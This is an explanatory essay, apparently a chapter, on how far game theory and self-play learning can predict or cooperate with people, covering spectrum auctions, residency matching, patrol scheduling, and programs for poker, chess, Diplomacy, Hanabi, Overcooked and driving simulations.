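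None of this requires advanced mathematics. Klemperer's *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (2002) argues that sophisticated auction theory can even do harm by distracting designers from attracting bidders and preventing collusion. His main example is a 1982 result by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber. If bidders' private information about the prize's value tends to agree, an ascending auction raises more on average than a sealed-bid one. The proof assumes a fixed number of bidders. Klemperer calculates that the effect might explain why one 3G auction raised 640 euros per person instead of 650, but actual revenues ranged from 20 to 650. He suspects that the Dutch planners chose an ascending auction partly for this small gain and lost far more by discouraging entry.

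The British team also knew a lot that it couldn't have deduced. It spent three years planning, tested designs in laboratory experiments and ran a long marketing campaign to attract bidders. It chose to hold the world's first 3G auction, before firms could learn which of them were strongest. Switzerland later copied the British rules, but by then the weaker firms knew they would probably lose. The Swiss government also allowed last-minute joint bids, so the field shrank from nine bidders to four in the week before the sale, and the four licences sold for little more than the minimum price.

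Germany's high revenue was partly luck. Deutsche Telekom kept pushing up the price, apparently to drive out a weaker firm, but stopped just as the price approached the level at which weaker firms had given up in Britain. Klemperer can't explain this as an attempt to maximise profit. He compares it to joining a queue and leaving in frustration before reaching the front.

### Advising a bidder in the 2006 American auction

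Game theorists also advise bidders. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, describe their work for SpectrumCo, a group of cable television companies that wanted to build a national wireless network. The American government was auctioning 1,122 licences, most of them regional or local. SpectrumCo risked spending heavily on licences for the interior of the country and then being unable to afford New York or Los Angeles.

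The order of sale affects this risk. Suppose a bidder would pay $10 million for licences A and B together, but nothing for either alone. A's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $10 million, and B's anything from 0 to $6 million. If the bidder buys both whatever they cost, its average profit is 10 − 5 − 3, or $2 million. If A sells first, the bidder should drop out when A's price passes $7 million, because B will cost another $3 million on average. This raises its average profit to $2.45 million. If B sells first, its average profit is at most $2.08 million. Selling A first is better for the bidder because it learns the more uncertain price before paying for anything.

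SpectrumCo was unsure what the coastal licences would sell for, and theory explains why it wanted those prices to rise first. But it also timed its bid to leave competitors little time to respond. In round nine, it doubled the bids on the large licences covering the Northeast and the West. Its closest rival, a group of satellite television companies, had about two hours to reconsider an investment of billions of dollars. Bulow and colleagues point out that the group's bidding team would have needed approval from senior managers at two companies in that time. The group soon left the auction. The bid may not have been the only reason, since expensive coastal licences suited the satellite companies badly, as they had more rural customers than the cable companies did.

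The advisers also forecast the auction's total revenue. They assumed that most large bidders had fixed budgets and would spend them on whichever licences were good value. Every round, they added up all the live bids, including competing firms' bids for the same licence. This total rises quickly at first, then levels off when the firms reach their budgets, even though prices are still climbing. In this auction it peaked at $14.2 billion, and final revenue was $13.9 billion.

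The forecast implied that the smaller licences would be a bargain. By Wednesday of that week, bids on the largest licences had reached $7.6 billion. If total spending was going to be about $14 billion, at most $6.7 billion remained for the smaller licences, which made up more than half of the spectrum. SpectrumCo had switched to the smaller licences on Tuesday, and it eventually paid less than $2.4 billion for licences covering 91 per cent of the population. Bulow and colleagues estimate that it saved more than $1.1 billion compared with the average prices that four large established carriers paid.

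This is the advisers' own account of a success, and they acknowledge that luck contributed. T-Mobile, another bidder, apparently had a game theorist too. *Experience of Peter Cramton Advising Bidders in Spectrum Auctions*, a list of another auction theorist's work, includes T-Mobile's purchases in the same auction. T-Mobile paid about 40 per cent more than SpectrumCo for each unit of spectrum. Two firms with expert advice can evidently get very different results, though T-Mobile may have wanted different licences.

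The forecast depended on data as well as theory. The advisers' model explains why live bids would level off if budgets were fixed, but the advisers used past auctions to check whether budgets limited bidders. The pattern failed in 2008, when live bids peaked at $25.6 billion and the auction raised $19.6 billion. Google accounted for much of the gap. It had bid $4.7 billion for a national package, mainly to push the price past a threshold that would oblige the winner to open its network to other firms' devices and software. It stopped bidding when Verizon topped its offer. Many people had predicted this from what they knew about Google's business.

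A firm can also use theory to influence its rivals. Klemperer describes how Pacific Telephone hired a well-known auction theorist before an auction in 1995 to give seminars to the rest of the industry. The seminars explained the winner's curse, which means that when nobody is sure what a prize is worth, the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated it most. Pacific Telephone already ran California's local phone network and knew the market, so any firm that outbid it there had particular reason to worry that it had overpaid. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 a head, compared with $31 for the Chicago licence, which analysts considered less valuable. No bidder had such an advantage in Chicago. Klemperer doesn't separate the effect of the seminars from that of Pacific Telephone's local advantages. If the seminars did work, they did so by appealing to rivals' ability to reason, whereas manipulation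 usually exploits people's weaknesses.

### Why applicants should rank hospitals truthfully

In many markets, people can gain by hiding what they want. Mechanism designers try to prevent this with strategy-proof procedures, in which nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. A well-known example is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. A version of it matches American medical graduates with hospital training programmes.

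Each applicant ranks the programmes, and each programme ranks the applicants. A computer then sends every application to the applicant's first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest. Each rejected application goes to the next programme on the applicant's list, which may drop an applicant it was holding to make room for one it ranks higher. The process stops when no rejected applicant has a programme left to try.

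In deferred acceptance, hospitals accept applicants provisionally, so applicants don't need to predict what anyone else will do. Suppose that Maya prefers City Hospital to County Hospital, and that each has one place. She applies to City first, but City prefers Priya, who also wants to go there, and rejects Maya. Maya's application then goes to County, which has provisionally accepted Noah but prefers Maya, so it drops Noah and accepts her. Maya lost nothing by trying City first. If County's acceptance of Noah had been final, she would have needed to guess how popular each hospital was before deciding which to put first.

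The American version has extra features that make it slightly imperfect. But *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) cites simulations covering five years in which at most nine applicants a year, out of more than 20,000, could have gained by misreporting.

### How many people misreport anyway

Rees-Jones surveyed 579 medical students shortly after they submitted their real lists. About 17 per cent said their list did not match their true preferences, and 5 per cent said they had chosen it strategically. Most of the others who reported a mismatch mentioned family or location, so they may have taken "preferences" to mean their views of the programmes themselves.

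Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, avoided this ambiguity by paying students. They asked 1,714 medical students, who had just submitted their real lists, to rank five imaginary programmes, each with a gift card of known value. The same procedure would then assign each student to a programme and its card. To earn the most, students should have ranked the programmes by card value, but 23 per cent did not. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of this gap comes from the test scores the researchers assigned, because students given low scores earned less and also misreported more often.

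Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer's *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* reports similar evidence from real admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, and the funding was prestigious and came with no conditions. Of the 704 preference lists that could reveal a misreport about funding, 137 either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one in the same programme or left the funded one out. The organisers had repeatedly told applicants that they could not gain by misreporting.

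Applicants might misreport because of pressure from hospital programmes rather than confusion, but pressure doesn't seem to explain much of the misreporting in the surveys. Only 16 of the students that Rees-Jones surveyed said that a programme had offered to rank them higher in return for a high place on their list, and three of those had misreported. In the gift card experiment, where the programmes were imaginary and put no pressure on anyone, nearly a quarter of students still misreported. *A conditional match rate anomaly and ranking pressure in residency matching programs* (2025) examines how real programmes might influence the lists that applicants submit.

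People seem more likely to misreport their preferences when they expect to be unpopular. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, in which people ranked prizes after receiving a hint about how early they would get to choose. They estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the least favourable hint as after the most favourable. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews several markets and finds that misreporting is often associated with expecting strong competition and with lower cognitive ability. Perhaps some applicants leave out their favourites because they can't bear to be refused, or because they think listing them would waste a place.

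Theory correctly predicts what roughly four in five of these people do, much better than it did for Lucy and Pete. But anyone who assumed that every list was truthful would misunderstand what many applicants want, especially the weaker ones.

### Obvious and unobvious strategies

Li explains many of these mistakes by distinguishing strategies that are best from strategies that are obviously best. Suppose you would pay up to $50 for a painting. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. You can't do better than to bid $50, because bidding more wins you extra auctions only when the price is at least $50, and bidding less may lose you a bargain. In an ascending auction, the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches $50.

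People find this easier to see in the ascending auction. At a price of $40, you get nothing if you leave, and you can't lose money if you stay until $50. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, wherever a player might first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Bidding $50 in the sealed auction fails this test because you might lose the auction and get nothing, whereas a bid of $60 might win the painting for $1. To see why $50 is still better, you have to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

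Truthful ranking in deferred acceptance fails the test too, since Maya might imagine getting no place with an honest list and getting County with a dishonest one. Designers can't always fix this. Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite a proof that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can guarantee a stable match, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Markets that need stability must rely on participants, or whoever advises them, to reason fairly well.

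Li's definition requires no measurements, so a science-only AI could apply it to any set of rules and find where people might go wrong. It is less clear that the AI would have come up with the definition itself. Economists had a reason to look for a stricter definition because they had watched people misbid in sealed-bid auctions for decades.

### Random patrols

In a security game, a defender has too few patrols to cover every target, and an attacker can watch before choosing where to strike. If the patrols follow a regular pattern, the attacker waits for a gap. The defender therefore commits to a probability of guarding each target and uses those probabilities to draw each day's patrol at random. The attacker can learn the probabilities but not where tomorrow's patrol will be.

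Suppose one ranger protects two waterholes, North and South, from a poacher. If the poacher visits North while the ranger is elsewhere, he gains 10 and the reserve loses 10. At South both figures are 4. If he meets the ranger at either, he loses 2 and the reserve loses nothing. When the ranger is at North with probability p and otherwise at South, the poacher expects 10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p from North and 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 from South. These are equal when p is 2/3. If the ranger goes to North slightly more often than that, a poacher who knows the probabilities prefers South, and the reserve loses about 2.67 a day on average. The ranger gains by letting him learn the probabilities, because he then chooses the less valuable waterhole.

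But a poacher who has watched for only a few days may not know the schedule well, and might lean towards assuming that the ranger divides her time evenly. Researchers call this anchoring. If he gives that assumption a quarter of the weight in his estimate, he will think a ranger who spends two-thirds of her time at North is there only 62.5 per cent of the time. He will then go to North, and the reserve will lose 3.33 a day. The table compares five schedules.

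| Ranger's time at North | Loss if the poacher knows the schedule | Loss if he leans towards an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Just over two-thirds | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Five days in seven, at random | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 72 per cent | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| Always | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The best schedule against the well-informed poacher is risky against the other poacher. A ranger who goes to North five days in seven loses an average of 2.86 wherever the poacher goes. To work out that schedule, she needs to know what the waterholes are worth to the reserve but nothing about the poacher. In this example, a good model of the poacher reduces her average loss only slightly, though the gain could be larger with other numbers.

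A fitted model can also be wrong. If the poacher makes quantal response errors, as in the formula Zhu and colleagues used, the ranger should spend about 74 per cent of her time at North when η is 0.5 and about 94 per cent when η is 0.1. If she spends 94 per cent of her time there and the poacher in fact makes no errors, the reserve loses 3.76 a day.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes a 2009 experiment by James Pita, Manish Jain and colleagues that tested such schedules on people, who played attackers after seeing a limited sample of the defender's choices. A schedule that allowed for anchoring protected the targets better than the others tested. This result supports adding some psychology to the model, although the participants risked much less than real attackers do.

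*Stackelberg vs. Nash* also shows mathematically that a defender can sometimes choose a patrol schedule without knowing whether attackers watch the patrols. In security games where any patrol could also cover fewer targets than it normally does, the best schedule against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium schedule against one who doesn't. These games include the one behind ARMOR, a system that randomises security patrols at Los Angeles airport.

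Poaching suits fitted models better than terrorism does, because poachers return often enough to leave a record. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) cites work by Rong Yang and colleagues on adapting patrols to poachers, as well as a method for computing the best patrols against an attacker who makes quantal response errors. But rangers mostly find snares where they patrol, so a model fitted to their reports may wrongly indicate that poachers avoid places that rangers neglect. Researchers are still looking for ways to protect defenders from such errors, and *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proposes deceiving the attacker as insurance against having the wrong model of him.

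### When a designer can know less about people

A designer needs to know least about people when a good result doesn't depend on what they do, as with the ranger who goes to North five days in seven. It also helps if people can easily see what is best for them and have good reason to do it. Mobile operators with billions of euros at stake and hired advisers meet this condition better than nervous applicants. The designer still has to know what people want. That is safer to assume for a profit-seeking firm than for a nurse who minds that the administrators got a larger raise, but even Google was bidding for something other than the licence.

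People can act outside an auction's rules, as Telfort did when it threatened to sue and as newcomers did when they made deals with Dutch operators. To anticipate such moves, a designer has to know about the country's courts and regulators as well as its firms. The Dutch sale also shows that rules that work in one country can fail in another where the number of operators differs by one.

Some loopholes are in the rules themselves. In 2000, Turkey auctioned two telephone licences one after the other and set the minimum price of the second at the winning bid for the first. One firm bid far more for the first licence than it would have been worth with a competitor holding the second. No rival would pay that much for the second, so it stayed unsold and the winner avoided the competition. Someone who knew almost nothing about Turkey could have found this strategy by reading the rules, and could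 then have either warned the government or advised the firm.

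## Game-playing programs trained with little or no human data

Developers give a self-play program the rules of a game and a score to maximise, and it learns by playing against copies of itself. It starts with random moves and gradually makes more of the ones that win. It may play millions of games without facing a person or seeing a game between people. Such programs are the closest existing systems to a reasoner that has mastered a strategic problem and knows nothing about humans. They are much narrower than a science-only AI would be, since they can't apply what they learned in chess to a pay dispute. But researchers have tested them with and against people for years.

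### What minimax play guarantees

Let u(x, y) be the average payoff to one player in a two-player zero-sum game when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. Either strategy may involve choosing at random. The opponent's payoff is −u(x, y). The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The expression on the left is the most she can secure if her opponent knows x and replies in the most damaging way. The one in the middle is the lowest average to which the opponent can hold her if she knows y. Because the two are equal, she has a minimax strategy x* for which

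u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y

In a two-player zero-sum game such as matching pennies, a player who can find her minimax strategy x* doesn't need a model of her opponent. If the game is balanced, its value v is 0, and playing x* means she can't lose on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) say in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

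The guarantee does not cover winning by a lot. Suppose someone plays rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average of 0.25. The minimax strategy plays each option a third of the time and averages 0 against any opponent.

| Strategy | Average against the rock-lover | Average if the opponent adapts perfectly |
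|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| The even mix in four rounds out of five, paper in the fifth | 0.05 | −0.2 |

To earn more than 0, a player has to learn something about the opponent and accept some risk. Learning takes many rounds. An opponent who chose evenly at random would still play rock ten or more times in 20 rounds about one time in eleven, so ten rocks are only weak evidence of a habit. Fifty in 100 rounds would be strong evidence, and a player can use the minimax strategy while she watches those rounds and lose nothing on average. In a zero-sum game, formal theory therefore lets a newcomer safely collect the social knowledge that the theory itself doesn't supply.

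Minimax play usually gains more from opponents' mistakes than it does in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice does equally well against the even mix. In chess and poker, many moves do worse than others. A poker player who keeps paying to stay in with hopeless cards loses money to a minimax opponent, even one who has never noticed the habit. A program can therefore beat people badly without any information about them, because it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

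### Poker, Stratego and Avalon

A poker player can use arithmetic to work out how often to bluff, without knowing what makes people gullible. Suppose the pot holds $100 and she bets another $100, sometimes with a winning hand and sometimes with nothing. Her opponent can pay $100 for a chance at the $200 now on the table. If a third of her bets are bluffs, paying earns him $200 × 1/3 − $100 × 2/3, or nothing on average, and so does folding.

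In 2015 a team led by Michael Bowling announced that it had solved a two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2017 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. Bakhtin and colleagues count both among the successes of self-play, along with a 2019 program for six-player poker, which has too many players for the minimax guarantee to hold. More recently, a self-play program reached superhuman strength at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, according to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

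Avalon is closer to everyday deceit. Some players secretly belong to a side that wants the group's missions to fail, and the others have to work out who they are from votes and mission results. In 2019 Jack Serrino, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reported that DeepRole, a program that had learned Avalon by self-play, did better than human players in online games with people, both as a teammate and as an opponent. This is some evidence that reasoning can replace social data, since DeepRole had to infer what particular people were hiding. But the rules helped a good deal by specifying what each side wants and limiting what players can do. A newcomer to a hospital, for example, is told much less about what people there want and can do.

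The newest game-playing systems are less useful as evidence here because they have learned from huge amounts of human writing, so their results don't show what a program ignorant of people could do. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with general models of this kind, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which researchers now test on unfamiliar games without instructions. Older, specialized programs are better evidence, although Luo and colleagues warn that playing one game well is a separate achievement from transferring that skill to another.

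### Predicting human chess moves

Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and the website Lichess has records of over a billion games between people. Researchers can therefore test whether a program that plays better than people can also predict their moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, gave programs positions from Lichess games and compared the programs' moves with the ones people had played. They sorted the players into nine skill bands, with about 500,000 positions for each. They left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and rushed moves at the end of games.

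The study compared three kinds of chess program. Stockfish evaluates positions with rules that human experts wrote and searches many moves ahead. Leela learned by self-play, following the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Maia, the researchers' own program, has a neural network like Leela's, but it learned from human games and doesn't search ahead. They trained nine versions of Maia, each on games by players in a different rating band.

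Maia predicted between 46 and 52 per cent of moves. No version of Stockfish or Leela got above 46 per cent. A player has more than 30 legal moves on average (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2024), so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Stockfish and Leela were therefore far better than chance, even though nobody designed them to predict people. People try to find good moves, so a program that finds good moves will often find theirs. Here theory did give skill at predicting people, probably more than someone who considers theory empty would expect, although some of those moves must have been obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

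The programs were worse at accounting for differences between people. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted players at almost every level, including weak ones, better than the weakened versions, which search fewer moves ahead. Leela's accuracy was about the same for all levels. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on.

In the guessing game, a theorist could get close to what people do by assuming that they reason for only a step or two, but the equivalent assumption in chess made predictions worse. Beginners evidently differ from experts in more than how far they look ahead, and someone who has never watched beginners would have trouble guessing what they do. *Modeling the Centaur* reports, for example, that people favour captures and checks over quieter moves, and that they overlook good moves at the edge of the board more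 often than moves in the centre. Maia has the same bias towards captures and checks, which it could only have learned from human games.

Later programs that predict human chess moves are still trained on human games. *Maia-2* (2024) used Lichess games from 2013 to 2023. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still used the original Maia as its baseline.

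McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict when a player is about to make a serious mistake, and it did much better than the simpler methods they compared it with. That network would help someone set traps for a particular opponent, though Leela can win without it.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

Self-play keeps a program learning in a zero-sum game because each copy gains by finding a weakness in the other, but in a cooperative game this pressure disappears as soon as the copies find an arrangement that works. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a tiny game. Two players, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid that has two green squares, one up and one down, and they score when they stand on different green squares. A pair of copies might settle on red going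 up and blue going down, after which neither has a reason to try anything else. Another pair, trained separately, might settle on the reverse. If red from one pair then meets blue from the other, both head for the same square.

Both pairs have reached an equilibrium, so the programs face the same problem as the couple in the department store. More computing power wouldn't help. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that if a cooperative game let players send any message they liked, programs training from scratch would almost certainly not invent English. They might communicate perfectly with each other but be useless as partners for an English speaker.

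### Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes rivalry with cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A player's armies can support someone else's attack, and winning without such help is almost impossible. In the version Bakhtin and colleagues studied, players can't send messages, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

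An earlier program called DORA learned Diplomacy by self-play alone. It became stronger than any human in a two-player version, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player version, it played very well with copies of itself but poorly with other players. The two versions have much the same units and movement rules, so the difference in results came mainly from the need to cooperate in the seven-player game.

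Bakhtin and colleagues built a program called Diplodocus, which also learns by self-play but pays a penalty for straying from human habits. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Call the probability that it gives to an action τ(a), and let Q(a) be the average score that the action would have earned so far. Once the calculation settles, the program chooses actions with probabilities

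π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where λ controls how closely it follows people. Suppose people choose action A nine times in ten and B once in ten, but B would raise the final score by 5 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the program chooses B about 15 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B 94 per cent of the time. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of λ, some of them quite high, and uses a low value for itself. In effect, it expects the others to play like people who avoid the worst blunders, and it looks for a strong reply.

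The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. Each of the four programs played 50 games. An equal share of the points among seven players would be about 14 per cent. The ranks in the table are among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

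| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held close to human habits | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, held to them more loosely | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

Fifty games is a small sample when scores vary so much, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to luck. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and all three picked a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

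DORA's result is better than it first looks. It was trained without any human games and played against six people who shared habits it hadn't learned, yet it got close to an equal share of the points. A reasoner without social knowledge might therefore be mediocre at diplomacy rather than helpless.

Starting with human data wasn't enough to fix the problem. One program began as an imitation of human players and then improved through ordinary self-play, but its play drifted away from theirs as training went on. Against a mixed group of programs it scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for DORA and 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus. A program can lose what it learned from human play if its training objective doesn't reward staying close to that play.

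### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, partners see each other's cards but not their own. They take turns to play a card, discard one or give a limited hint, such as which of the partner's cards are red. They try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Researchers often use Hanabi to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, because players have to consider why their partner chose a particular hint.

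Programs trained by self-play score almost perfectly when they play with copies of themselves. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite one that averages 24.61 points. But the copies can use hints as a private code, in which "these cards are red" might mean "discard your oldest card", and a human partner would not understand it. Dizdarević and colleagues regard play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as unsolved. They used more than 100,000 human games to build stand-ins for human players, so that other researchers can test their programs at low cost. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data. The people in those games also followed conventions, which came from a collection developed by players on one website, and a newcomer would have to study them.

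Off-belief learning avoids private codes by reasoning in steps. The level 1 program treats hints as plain statements of fact and infers nothing from the partner's choice of hint. Each higher-level program plays well with a partner one level below it. The method uses no human data and resembles the level-k model, applied to partners instead of opponents.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 241 people played Hanabi with several kinds of programs. Each person played four games with one program and four with another, then rated both as teammates. Off-belief programs got some of the highest ratings. This seems to support optimism about theory, because a few steps of reasoning about a partner's reasoning had produced a partner that people liked.

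Two other methods try to prepare programs for unfamiliar partners. Other-Play stops a program from relying on arbitrary labels, and Any-Play trains it with varied partners. Programs from both methods scored over 16 points on average with unrelated programs, compared with 13.5 for the level 4 off-belief program. But people gave them low ratings, and the one from Other-Play did no better than a program that follows hand-written rules. Evidently, a program can work well with unfamiliar programs without working well with unfamiliar people, so researchers need to ask people too.

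Decision theory can describe a pattern in people's complaints. Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the program had played a card, the program already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Such a move is worse than the alternatives whatever the partner does. A designer with no human data could have programmed a system to avoid those moves, but probably couldn't have predicted how much they would annoy people.

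Siu and colleagues couldn't include programs that imitate human players because the developers hadn't released them, so their study doesn't show how much human data would have helped. They also mainly measured whether people liked a partner, which was only weakly related to the team's score.

### Varying the partners or the kitchen

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it without getting in each other's way. Researchers have used it to test several ways of preparing a program to play with unfamiliar people.

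Fictitious Co-Play trains a program with many partners that learned by self-play, including copies saved early in training, when they still played badly. Practice with these weaker copies teaches the program to cope with beginners. In a cooking game, a program trained only with experts might wait for a plate that a beginner will never bring.

Jha and colleagues trained a program with a single self-play partner but varied the kitchen, using software that can generate about 10^17 layouts. A rule like "red goes up" fails when the layout changes, so the program has to learn something more general, such as watching where the other cook is heading. They tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, which adds random moves to the partner's play during training and teaches the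 program to predict what the partner will do. But people preferred working with their program, and it bumped into them less often than E3T did.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, have one program search for partners that another program handles badly. The difficulty is that the worst partner is someone who refuses to help. When they simply looked for low scores, the search kept returning partners who, for example, stood still in a corner. So they measured

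regret = V(P, P) − V(P, C)

where V(P, P) is the score when two copies of partner P work together, and V(P, C) is the score when P works with the program in training, C. A partner who always stands still scores nothing with a copy of itself, so it causes no regret. A partner who is good at the job but does it in an unfamiliar way causes a lot. With 40 people in two kitchens, the program that trained this way scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method in the harder kitchen. In the other kitchen there was no significant difference.

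The table sets out which of the methods tested with people had used human play in training.

| Method | Game | Human play used in training | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Diplomacy | None | Slightly below an equal share |
| Diplodocus | Diplomacy | Yes, as a model to stay close to | First and third |
| Off-belief learning | Hanabi | None | Among the best-rated partners |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Overcooked | None | Lower scores than varied kitchens |
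| E3T | Overcooked | None | Higher scores than varied kitchens, but lower ratings |
| Varied kitchens | Overcooked | None | Preferred partner |
| Search for regret | Overcooked | None, though an imitation of people helped to test it | Best score in the harder kitchen |

In Chaudhary and colleagues' study, the search for regret used no imitations of real players, but in the harder kitchen it beat a rival that had trained with them. So in a small enough world, a program can do without human data if it practises with a wide enough range of partners or places. Overcooked is a very small world with only a few sensible ways to share the work, so a program that has practised with most of them has probably met something close to how people do it.

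The developers also supplied some knowledge of people without meaning to. They chose what to vary, and they knew from earlier studies which methods had failed with human partners. A science-only AI would have to decide for itself which differences between partners matter, and in a pay dispute there could be very many.

Researchers designed these methods to make programs helpful. Jha and colleagues note a lack of good research on whether similar training could produce a machine that can harm people it has never met. In Overcooked, the program and the person share a goal, so the results provide little evidence on that question.

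### Thirty minutes of human driving

Some programs need a little human data, and Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much. They trained programs to drive in a simulator that recreates nine-second street scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. A vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 point for hitting something or leaving the road. During self-play, the same program controlled every vehicle, for a total of about 63 years of simulated driving.

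A program trained with such a simple reward can learn to reach its destination in ways that people would find alarming. The rules allow it to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as the other copies of the program predict it. Developers can try to prevent this by adding rewards one at a time. One earlier driving system needed nine such rewards, each adjusted by hand.

Cornelisse and colleagues used recordings of human drivers instead. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of driving, then froze it. After that they trained a new program from scratch by self-play to minimise

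L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E_o[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

Here θ stands for the program's adjustable numbers. L_PPO comes from a standard training method and pushes the program towards actions that earn more reward. The rest of the formula penalizes the program for driving unlike a person. This penalty compares the program's probabilities for each action, π_θ, with the imitation's, τ, in each situation o that the program encounters. The weight λ controls the strength of the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary self-play.

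D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another. Suppose a car is edging out of a side street, and the imitation brakes with probability 0.9 and carries on with probability 0.1. A program that matches these probabilities exactly gets no penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.37 for a program that brakes half the time and about 1.76 for one that brakes a tenth of the time.

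The researchers tested each program in 10,000 new scenes, where it controlled one car while the other vehicles followed paths that people had taken. The table shows the percentage of tests with each result.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without mishap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
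| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Training on half an hour of recorded driving, about 0.04 per cent of Waymo's training recordings, cut the programs' at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Sixty times as much data did not reduce them further. The programs also left larger gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions, and their trips took 64 time steps on average, up from 38.

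With ten minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4 per cent, though the margins of error overlap, while collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. Even with 30 minutes, cars left the road more than twice as often as with self-play alone, and the share of trips without any mishap hardly changed. But the collisions that remained with human data were milder. With self-play alone, 23 per cent of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2 per cent in a version that used human data.

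Human data was far less useful without the simulated experience. An established imitation method trained on the same 30 minutes of human driving had at-fault collisions in 12.5 per cent of tests. With 52 days of driving, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent, still more than twice the rate for self-play plus 30 minutes. Once a program has learned to steer and avoid obstacles, it apparently needs human data mainly to learn which of several workable conventions people follow.

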